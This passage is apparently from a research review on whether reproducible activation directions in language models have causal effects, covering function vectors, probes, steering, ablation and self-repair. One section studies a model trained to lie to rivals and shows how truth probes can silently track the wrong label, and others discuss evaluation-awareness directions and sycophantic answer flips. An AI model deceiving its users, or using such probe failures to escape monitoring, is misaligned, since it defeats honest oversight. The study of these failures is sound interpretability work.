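Noël did not steer any model or remove any direction, so the study leaves open which of the 36 directions, if any, affects behaviour.

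### Function vectors across formats

A direction that changes with the wrapper can still have a strong causal effect. Function vectors, which come from research on in-context learning, are the clearest examples. If a prompt lists "hot → cold" and "big → small" and then gives "clean →", a language model will usually infer the task from the examples and continue with "dirty". Adding a function vector to the model's activations can make it perform such a task even without the examples.

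Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built function vectors from the outputs of attention heads. They chose the heads by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on prompts with working examples and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Run it on corrupted prompts, in which the examples no longer follow a rule ("house → cold").
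3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Rank the heads by their average rise, and add up the outputs of the top few.

The method therefore selects heads for their causal effect. Opiełka and colleagues applied it to seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and translations. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each format and tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

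In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. These vectors are sums of outputs, not differences between positive and negative examples, so the format's contribution does not cancel out. That probably explains part of the high similarity within formats, but the low similarity across formats is still real.

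The model's use of different heads does not fully explain why open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produce different vectors. Three heads ranked among the top ten in every format, and even their outputs were nearly perpendicular between the two types of prompt. Letter answers do not explain the difference either, because the multiple-choice vectors remained separate when the model had to answer with a word.

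Opiełka and colleagues then patched activations from one format into another. Patching a single head's activations from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, although the vectors for the two formats were nearly perpendicular. Patching from open-ended English prompts into multiple-choice prompts raised it by at most 0.02. Between French and English open-ended prompts, the largest rises were 0.41 one way and 0.22 the other. A low cosine between formats therefore did not rule out a causal effect across them, but the effect was uneven.

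Concept vectors are sums of the outputs of a second set of heads, selected for comparison because their outputs were similar for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format. In all four models, none of the top five heads for stability were among the top five for causal effect. Patching between formats did not identify the stable heads either. Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples.

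Concept vectors worked when the prompt already contained the relation. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed three antonym examples with two English-to-French translations, then asked about a new word. For "salty", the unsteered model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, after they added an antonym vector from each format.

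| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

This is one query in one model, but it fits the broader results. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts strongly affected the output, but by producing the bracket that begins a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats but usually had weaker effects, and they were consistent partly because their heads were selected for consistency. Requiring stability across formats would have ruled out the function vectors, which are built from the heads with the largest causal effects.

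### Function vectors across templates

Smaller changes in wording do much less damage. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested twelve tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using eight templates per task. The antonym templates included "The opposite of {X} is" and "What is the antonym of {X}?" Each function vector was the mean for correct examples minus the mean for incorrect ones. Nadaf added each template's vector to prompts in each of the other seven templates, giving 4,032 source-target pairs across all tasks and models.

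In the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, nine tasks passed a minimum accuracy of 10%. Their accuracy averaged 0.61 when the vector and the test prompt used the same template, and 0.56 when they used different ones. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 0.83 to 0.66. Whether the two templates had the same style, such as a question or a formal statement, made no detectable difference in any model.

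The cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer. Once the analysis accounted for the task, adding the cosine explained at most about 1% more of the variance in accuracy. A vector's accuracy on its own template was a much better predictor: it correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with accuracy on other templates, and some vectors steered badly on every template.

These accuracies are the best over all the layers and strengths that Nadaf tried, so they are somewhat inflated. The templates also name the task, so the model is told what to do before it is steered. All of them are short open-ended prompts, so they don't test the change from open-ended to multiple-choice that separated the function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues. But in both studies, the cosine between directions from different prompts is a poor substitute for testing whether each direction works on the other's prompts.

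### When two labels coincide

The wrapper problem is most severe when the concept and a competing explanation give exactly the same labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Under the rules, the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. When an ally asks, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials could be reading either one, and its training data cannot settle which, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

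On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so the two readings make opposite predictions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.1 for the prescribed answer, and vice versa. Jayabahu trained one version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, and it gave rivals a false answer every time. A probe trained on its ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The true bit was still readable from the same activations, since a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating the two labels.

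Aliasing does not determine which variable a probe will track. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth.

Testing on held-out ally trials cannot reveal the ambiguity, because the labels coincide there too. Jayabahu showed this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by varying the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals. A probe trained on one of these wordings and a probe trained on a reference wording both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

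A permutation null would not have revealed the problem either. The study includes one, with a value near 0.58, but uses it to check an ablation. After removing a direction from the activations, Jayabahu trained a new probe to see whether the bit was still readable. The measure was the larger of A and 1 − A, where A is the new probe's AUROC, so that the bit would also count as readable if the probe's predictions were inverted. The null was the 95th percentile of this measure over 20 shuffles of the labels. It is above 0.5 because taking the larger value and then a high percentile both raise it, and training on a small sample may raise it further.

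At layer 32 of Gemma, removing one direction left the bit perfectly readable (1.000). Removing two, four or eight directions lowered this to between 0.59 and 0.61, slightly above the nulls of 0.576 to 0.581. Behaviour hardly changed, but this is not evidence that the model doesn't use the bit, because the bit was still partly readable.

The same measure would turn the ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006 into 0.994, so the probe would easily pass against any null near 0.58. Its scores are strongly associated with the true bit, but it is unclear what they mean.

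The ally-trained direction, whose label was ambiguous, was also more effective for steering. Jayabahu steered at layer 32 in a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to deceive rivals, and measured the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. Across steering strengths, this share ranged from 0.16 to 0.93 with the ally-trained direction, but only from 0.37 to 0.52 with the direction trained on both kinds of trial. Both interventions pushed the same way on every trial, so they may have favoured the answer "1" without affecting anything specific to truth.

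### Designs that separate concept from wrapper

Researchers can hold out whole wrappers instead of individual items. They estimate the direction with some wrappers, then compare it with directions estimated from the held-out wrappers or score it on prompts that use those wrappers. In a crossed design like Noël's, the two sets should share no framing on either side, because a shared framing raises the cosine. Holding out wrappers tests whether the direction depends on particular wordings, but it cannot detect a cue that all the wrappers contain.

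Jayabahu's test of probes that distinguish honest from deceptive instructions in Gemma shows the limitation. The test used five wordings of the instructions. Four contrasted words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth was written to avoid such cues. At layer 8, probes trained on four wordings and tested on the remaining one scored at least 0.969 when the held-out wording contained the cue, but 0.404 when it was the fifth wording. With only the first four wordings, the probes would probably have passed the hold-out test. At layers 24 and 32, probes scored at least 0.974 on every held-out wording, which is better evidence of a signal that does not depend on the cue.

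Failing such a test does not rule out a causal effect, as function vectors show.

Averaging over paraphrases makes the wrapper part of a direction smaller. With K wrapper pairs whose wrapper parts are unrelated, its squared length falls to ‖τ‖²/K. If ‖τ‖² = 1.7‖μ‖², a direction from one wrapper pair has a cosine of 0.61 with the concept part, and a direction from ten has a cosine of 0.92. Averaging cannot remove anything the paraphrases share, which could be a lot if one language model writes them all. Even when μ is zero, the split-half cosine still tends to 1, because the leftover wrapper part is the same in both halves of a random item split. Researchers therefore need to split the wrappers as well as average over them.

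Noël estimated how much averaging over more wrapper pairs or items would help to rank models by evaluation awareness. The estimates use a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when new wrappers and items would always preserve the differences between models. The coefficient was 0.018 with one wrapper pair and one sample of items. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wrapper pairs. The differences Noël measured between models are therefore too small for any number of wrapper pairs to reach the conventional standard of 0.80. About nine pairs would be enough if the models differ as much as published scores imply. The exact values are uncertain because the estimates rest on four models.

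The wrapper pairs also have to be independent. Noël's 36 combinations pair each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings. Treating them as 36 separate samples gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, compared with 0.257 when the analysis accounted for the shared framings.

Writing both positive and negative examples in each of two wordings, A and B, can remove the wrapper part, τ. Subtracting negatives in B from positives in A gives μ + τ, and subtracting negatives in A from positives in B gives μ − τ. The average of the two results is μ, and half their difference is τ. Averaging cancels any wording effect that is the same for positive and negative examples, but not features that still go with the label in both wordings. If the concept has a different effect in each wording, the estimate of μ may be a poor guide to either.

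*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applied the same algebra to two labels that usually agree: whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. Lu had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model in a separate prompt whether its answer was right. Lu took the activations at the end of the answer, before the second prompt. The usual contrast, between correct answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects, is exactly the sum of a correctness direction and a self-judgement direction.

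The most informative cases are those where the model's judgement of an answer disagrees with the correctness label. When a direction fitted only to correctness labels in one subject was tested on the other, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons, which covered four models and transfer both ways between the subjects. After Lu separated self-judgement from correctness, the self-judgement direction transferred to the other subject in every case, but the correctness direction always scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

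However, Lu could not assign either label. The analysis includes only confident judgements on questions that a model answers correctly some of the time. Correct answers that a model confidently rejects may be unusual in other ways, so the result may not hold for ordinary answers.

Crossing works well for incidental features such as length, layout and answer letters. It is much harder when the wording itself conveys the concept. A paragraph announcing a test cannot also serve as an ordinary deployment prompt without changing its meaning, so studies of evaluation awareness rely more on varied wrappers and hold-out tests.

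When each wording appears with both labels, researchers can also shuffle labels only among examples with the same wording. This controls for wording, just as shuffling within questions controls for the question. If each wording has only one label, these shuffles change nothing and the p-value is 1, which is correct because the data cannot separate wording from label. Shuffling the same labels freely across wordings could give a p-value of 1/501 and hide the problem.

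When crossing is impossible, researchers can scramble the labels of whole framings. With six evaluation and six deployment framings around the same tasks, there are 924 ways to assign the labels but only 462 distinct lengths of the mean difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/462, or about 0.002. With three framings of each kind, it is 1/10. The test measures whether the evaluation framings differ from the deployment framings by more than the framings vary among themselves. It can rule out quirks of individual framings as the explanation, but it would still reject the null hypothesis if the only consistent difference were that every deployment framing denied that anyone was grading.

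## Why a reproducible direction can have no causal effect

Split-half stability and the permutation null depend on the mean difference between positive and negative examples and on how widely the individual differences scatter around that mean. The layers before the recording point determine both of these quantities, while the effect of shifting activations along the direction depends on the layers after that point.

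Let s be a score for some behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request, and let ∇s be its gradient at the recorded activation. For a small push of strength α along a unit direction v,

Δs ≈ α v·∇s = α ‖∇s‖ cos(v, ∇s)

In the running example with 2,000 pairs, the split-half cosine is 0.98. The squared length of the mean difference is about 1.01 with the real labels and 0.013 with scrambled ones. None of the 500 shuffles matches the real value, so the p-value is 1/501, the lowest possible. Neither result depends on ∇s. If ∇s is perpendicular to v, a small push along v leaves the score unchanged, and another 2,000 pairs would only make the estimate of v more precise.

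∇s is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to v, but chance alone would make it nearly perpendicular. If ∇s pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, its cosine with v would typically be about 0.04, and steering along v would have about 4% of the effect of an equal push along the gradient. Training adjusts the layers before and after the recording point together, so features that later layers use should line up with the gradient better than this, but a feature that researchers picked may not.

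The linear approximation is accurate only when the steering strength α is small. At larger α, a curvature term that grows with α² also matters, so a direction with no effect at low strength may have one at high strength. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) concludes that in its own experiments the linear approximation held only where steering had no effect.

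The gradient also differs between prompts. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) points out that the effect of a push can be predictable on every example and still average close to zero. If v·∇s is 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, a push along v changes every score but not the mean. Jayabahu checked one null steering result for such cancellation by choosing the sign of each push according to the true bit. The check could rule out cancellation only for trials where the bit was 0.

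### How a direction misses the gradient

The simplest case is a by-product, a direction that earlier layers write and later layers do not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) looked for by-products using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once. Removing features aligned only with a truth probe shifted the probe's readings by 0.24 in relative terms, while removing "shared" features, which were also tied to the model's behaviour, shifted them by 0.05. But removing the shared features changed the model's behaviour more. The result held across five random seeds, and when the study ranked features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. Removing the probe-only features still changed behaviour more than removing random ones, so later layers made some use of them.

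A direction may also consist mostly of a correlate of the true cause. Suppose positive and negative examples differ by 1 along an axis that no later layer uses, and by 0.1 along a perpendicular axis that causes the behaviour. The difference of means has a cosine of 0.10 with the second axis, so steering along the difference has a tenth of the effect of an equal step along the second axis. More data will not change these proportions. In *Copying Before Suppression*, removing the decoded direction made the behaviour worse, and control directions did not have the same effect, so the decoded direction did have a causal effect, though not the one its label suggested.

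A direction can have exactly zero effect if it is estimated at the wrong layer or token position. A transformer moves no information between positions after its last layer, so the final-layer activation at an earlier position cannot affect the prediction of the token that follows the prompt. A direction estimated from such activations could pass both checks perfectly, but steering there would not change that token's probabilities at any strength.

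Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe can easily produce less extreme mismatches. *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned small pretrained models to track the depth of nested brackets. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but removing its direction reduced the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. In a model with the recurrent Mamba architecture, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removing the direction reduced accuracy by less than a point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. These losses varied by about 20 points across four training runs, so the layers' exact order is uncertain.

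When later layers use a concept non-linearly, steering can have no average effect even though ablation disrupts the computation. Suppose these layers compute s = z₁z₂, where z₁ is the concept, z₂ is another feature, and each is independently 1 or −1. Steering that increases z₁ raises s when z₂ is 1 and lowers it equally when z₂ is −1, so the average effect is zero. Ablation sets z₁ to zero, so s is zero on every input and no longer carries information about either feature.

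*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a related case in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. At a middle layer, its measure of non-linear readability was above 0.7 for all five families of factual concepts, but its measure of linear access through the model's output projection was zero, and steering had no effect. The paper attributes this to non-linear encoding. The model may instead not yet have converted the facts into a form that affects the output, in which case steering was applied at the wrong layer.

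### Many directions with the same effect

Many directions can have the same effect on the score, so finding one that has an effect does not show that it is the only one or the right one. To first order, all directions with the same v·∇s change the score equally. The direction that *SteerCheck* audited had a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient. Two unit vectors that both have this cosine with the gradient, but are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.15², or about 0.02, with each other, so they are nearly perpendicular. A small step along either would still raise the score by the same amount.

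Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the argument from one score to the whole output. Let o be the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes next-token probabilities, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate of change of each logit along each dimension of the activation. For a small push,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

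If a vector v₀ lies in the null space of J (Jv₀ = 0), adding any multiple of it to v leaves αJv unchanged. Infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions therefore produce the same output, so no one could recover v from the model's behaviour. The proof of this proposition assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output.

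The proposition also applies only if J has a nonzero null space. A model has more vocabulary entries than activation dimensions, so J can have full rank, and then no nonzero vector leaves every logit exactly unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the effective rank is often low. That would provide directions with a small effect, but not necessarily any with no effect. J also differs between prompts, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt.

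Their experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For each of five traits, such as formality, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs, added a random perpendicular vector to it, and steered with both the original and the altered vector on 100 held-out prompts. Classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. The difference between the two vectors' average scores, divided by the scores' standard deviation (Cohen's d), averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

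They also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's d never exceeded 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was only 0.19. Vectors that point in partly opposite directions might produce the same behaviour, but d would also be small if neither vector changed sentiment much at that strength.

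The perturbed vectors were not equivalent in the sense of the proposition. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as steering with v had, whereas a vector from the null space would not have moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead stress that this movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits under v and under an unrelated vector of equal length. Geometry explains much of that, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, whereas v and its perturbed version are one length apart. If the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

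Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space has a similar weakness. They measured the variance of activations over 200 prompts and counted the dimensions above a threshold, finding 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama. Two hundred activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would have looked empty regardless of how the model used it. Variance also doesn't show what the output responds to, as Quemy's measurements in GPT-2 illustrate. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the null space estimated from activations matches the one the proposition assumes.

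In a further test on varied prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisier classifiers, but extra noise in the scores would usually make d smaller. The experiments therefore show only that coarse trait scores often cannot distinguish two steering vectors. The vectors may still have different effects.

The weaker claim is enough to show that a direction with an effect need not be unique, and other work supports this claim. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined steering vectors at different layers of a mathematics model. Steering at an early layer shifted later activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own vectors. The study also cites earlier evidence that perpendicular vectors can induce the same behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* describes its effects as specific to the learned direction but does not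 claim that this direction is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

All of this is consistent with a high split-half cosine, because other recipes may return different vectors that are equally stable and effective.

### Steering as a test of sufficiency

Researchers can intervene on a direction in three main ways, and each tests a different causal claim. Steering tests whether adding a component along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency). Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that component (necessity). Swapping activations between inputs tests whether the component carries the effect of changing one input into the other (mediation).

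Steering can succeed by pushing a component to values that never occur naturally. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested a latent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that is more active for people, films, songs and cities the model has no information about. Earlier work had made the model decline to answer by steering with this latent. Che and Li reproduced the result: steering raised the refusal rate on questions about these unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

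They then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the entity's name. A value near the 95th percentile of its natural range changed the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The much higher value reached in the original steering raised it by 12 points. Steering had a larger effect partly because it also acted on every later token of the prompt. The high value is enough to change the behaviour, but this result is little evidence of what the latent does at its normal values.

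### Ablation and information that survives it

Ablation tests whether a model needs information only if it makes that information unavailable. *Refit the Probe* gives a two-coordinate example. Suppose the activation is (y, y), where y is the label, and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover the label perfectly. If later layers use the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the label is still present. Performance survives if they use the second coordinate, although the model still depends on the label.

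The study trained small models on three tasks: bracket depth, parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) and composing permutations of three items. After removing a probe's direction, it trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, a transformer lost nearly a third of its task accuracy even though the depth was still perfectly readable.

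The difference of means does better than the probe in the two-coordinate example. It points along (1, 1), and removing that component leaves (0, 0). In general, removing the difference of means makes the average positive and negative activations identical in the data used to estimate it. A logistic regression refitted to those data then cannot do better than a constant guess, because the loss is convex and its slope at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the averages, which is now zero.

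But the guarantee covers only linear probes, at one layer and position, on the same data. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a classifier told a medical model's failures apart with 51.4% accuracy. Removing three contrastive directions lowered its accuracy to 25.8% on the data used to fit those directions. When the directions came from a separate split of the data, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The directions were badly estimated, so removing them took out noise specific to the fitting sample and left the signal in new examples.

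*Refit the Probe* removed more of the information with iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing or a budget runs out. On parity and permutations, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance when the whole set was removed, but at most 4% when random sets of the same size were removed. The models therefore relied heavily on representations that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed.

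This test also has limits. In many cases, a probe still beat chance after the study had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the bracket task, removing 100 random dimensions was also very destructive, so the study compares the sets after removing 32. In one training run on parity, removing 23 directions was enough to make the label unreadable to a linear probe, but the model solved the task as well as before. It may have used a non-linear encoding that survived the removal.

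Information removed at one token can also survive at others. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer steering to ablation, because a model that attends to the same information at several positions can rebuild a behaviour that researchers removed at one of them. For Che and Li's refusal direction, setting the component to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while ablating it at every layer and position lowered them by 45.

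### Compensation by other components

Even when ablation removes a component completely, other parts of the model may offset the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the offsetting components are active all along, although self-repair has usually looked like backup components switching on in response to damage.

Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score for the right answer, and a later component subtracts an amount proportional to the neuron's signal, in this case 4. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. Someone who saw only the ablation would conclude either that the neuron contributes little or that another component had compensated for its removal.

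A single deletion cannot distinguish a constant counterweight from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They used pairs of true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found one or two "core" neurons per model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint. Setting the neuron to a value c gives a dose of

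λ = 2(m − c) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the two statements, and −1 is the partner's value. They then measured the contribution E of each later component at several doses. For most components it followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core neuron, and γ is the strength of the coupling. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in contributions at the half doses, depending on the model. A backup that switched on would have produced a bend instead of a straight line. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative γ.

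The formula also shows how arbitrary a standard ablation can be. If a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −9, whereas setting it to 9 would be enough to remove the difference between the statements. Directional ablation has the same problem whenever the average component along the direction is far from zero. Replacing the activation with its dataset average gives a dose near zero on average, but pairs with a small difference can still receive large doses.

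A constant counterweight reduces the effect of steering as well as ablation, because ∇s includes every path from the activation to the output. A backup that switched on only after damage would hide a component's role from ablation but not from steering. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence favours counterweights, but it comes from one task, read at one token, and from components they selected because their output weights promoted or suppressed words about truth.

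### Swapping activations and mediation

Swapping a component's value between inputs keeps it within its natural range. Che and Li paired inputs that produce a behaviour with similar inputs that don't. Installation copies the component's value from the first input into the second, and removal copies it the other way. They divided each effect by the natural difference in behaviour, so a score of 1 means that the swap accounts for the whole difference. In a third test, rescue, they disturbed a layer before the component, restored the component's natural value, and measured how much of the damage this undid.

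| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, 147 latents, small Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

Both known–unknown directions are differences of means. In Llama, unknown entities raised the share of declined questions by about 45 percentage points. Installing the direction's value reproduced about 40 of those points, but removing it eliminated only about 3. This would happen if several components carried the information and any one of them were enough. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, which would happen if several components were needed together. A researcher who ran only one of the two swaps could have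 reached opposite conclusions about the same direction, depending on which swap they chose.

Swapping the value along a direction can also create an effect through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks the concept but no later layer uses it, while later layers do use the second coordinate, which is 0 for every input. A researcher tests v = (1, 1)/√2 by taking an input with activation (−1, 0) and replacing its value along v with that of an input with activation (1, 0). The edited activation is (0, 1). Because the second coordinate is now 1, the output may change, although neither original input would have affected the output through that coordinate. Che and Li note that the known demonstration of this problem concerns activations inside a layer, and that the residual stream is thought to be less prone to it. They still limit their conclusions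 to the particular edit, because a natural value along one direction does not guarantee a natural activation overall.

### Controls for a null result

A null result from an intervention could mean that the direction has no effect, that the intervention did not work as intended, or that the measurement could not detect the effect. In small Pythia models, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected latents that were unusually active before particular tokens. The selection test rejected all 16 artificial null features, but ablation confirmed a specific effect on the associated token for only 45% of the selected latents, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. Some of the other 55% may have had effects that the ablation test missed, so the study also ran positive controls to measure that test's sensitivity.

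For ablation, the first control is to refit a probe on the altered activations. If the new probe can still read the label, the null result is not evidence about whether the model needs it. The second control is to check that the activations varied enough along the direction for its removal to matter. In a pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, *Refit the Probe* found that activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but the paper treats this result as uninterpretable because it requires a direction to have at least three times the variance of a random one.

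It also helps to confirm that the intervention changed the model's output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction at all 80 layers of a model as a control. The text changed in 42 of 50 completions in one split of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study remained. The control's null result therefore could not be due to code that failed to alter the model.

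A positive control makes the same kind of edit, at the same layer and token, along a direction that is expected to change behaviour. Che and Li set the component along a refusal direction to its average value for refused prompts, and refusals rose by 29 percentage points. An edit within the natural range could therefore change behaviour, which makes the weak result for the unknown-entity latent more credible. When no such direction is available, researchers can steer along ∇s, which should have the largest effect of any small push of the same length.

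Copying the entire activation at the same layer and token shows how much any direction there could achieve. Che and Li asked questions that referred to entities by a rare alias or by their common name, and accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the relevant information was present at that layer and token. Copying only the value of the known-entity latent changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 1.6. Even the top of that interval is about a seventh of the gain from using the common name.

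## Experiments that set reproducibility against intervention

Testing whether reproducible directions are more likely to be causally effective requires running both kinds of test on the same directions. The evaluation-awareness directions that Noël re-measured have only been tested for reproducibility. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, built them from 203 contrastive pairs in 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but neither steered along them nor removed them. The best AUROC for each model in separating evaluation prompts from ordinary requests ranged from 0.586 to 0.873. Manek also asked each model directly which kind of prompt it was reading. The models' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their AUROC (correlation about −0.09). The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the highest AUROC, but it gave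 a usable answer on only 60% of items and was right on 51% of those.

The two reproducibility checks give conflicting results for these directions. The split-half cosine was high, but Noël found that directions from scrambled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across eight combinations of model and prompt layout. When Noël resampled the test items, the layer with the best AUROC ranged over a median of 26% of a model's layers, and as much as 83%, so it would be a poor guide to where to intervene.

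### A permutation test, an accuracy bar and three ablations

Aamir and Bin Adil come closest to a direct comparison. They fixed a permutation test and an accuracy threshold before collecting data, then ablated directions above and below the threshold. They used eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. A user then pushed back with simple doubt, an appeal to authority, distress, or the opinions of other people, and the model answered again. A conversation counts as a flip if the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and as a hold if it kept the correct one.

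For each question that produced both flips and holds, Aamir and Bin Adil subtracted the average activation for holds from the average for flips, at the last token before the second answer. The direction is the average of these differences over questions. To score a question's conversations, they refitted the direction without that question. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and was more than two standard deviations above the mean AUROC of 20 refits with labels shuffled within questions.

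| Model | AUROC | Permutation threshold | Change in flip rate after ablation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | not run |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | not run |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | not run |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | not run |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | not run |
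| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] |

Seven of the eight directions beat their permutation threshold, but only three reached an AUROC of 0.70. Each threshold is rough because it comes from twenty shuffles, which gives it a standard error of about 0.4 null standard deviations. It also does not correct for choosing the best layer. If the null AUROCs centre on 0.5, Qwen 1.5B's result is more than three standard deviations above them and would probably still beat a threshold corrected for the number of layers, but Llama 1B's probably would not.

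The ablation experiments removed the direction at every layer and counted flips on held-out questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the ablation. In Qwen 7B, the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a relative reduction of about 27%. The share of conversations in which the model withdrew its answer without giving another also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model had not simply stopped committing to answers.

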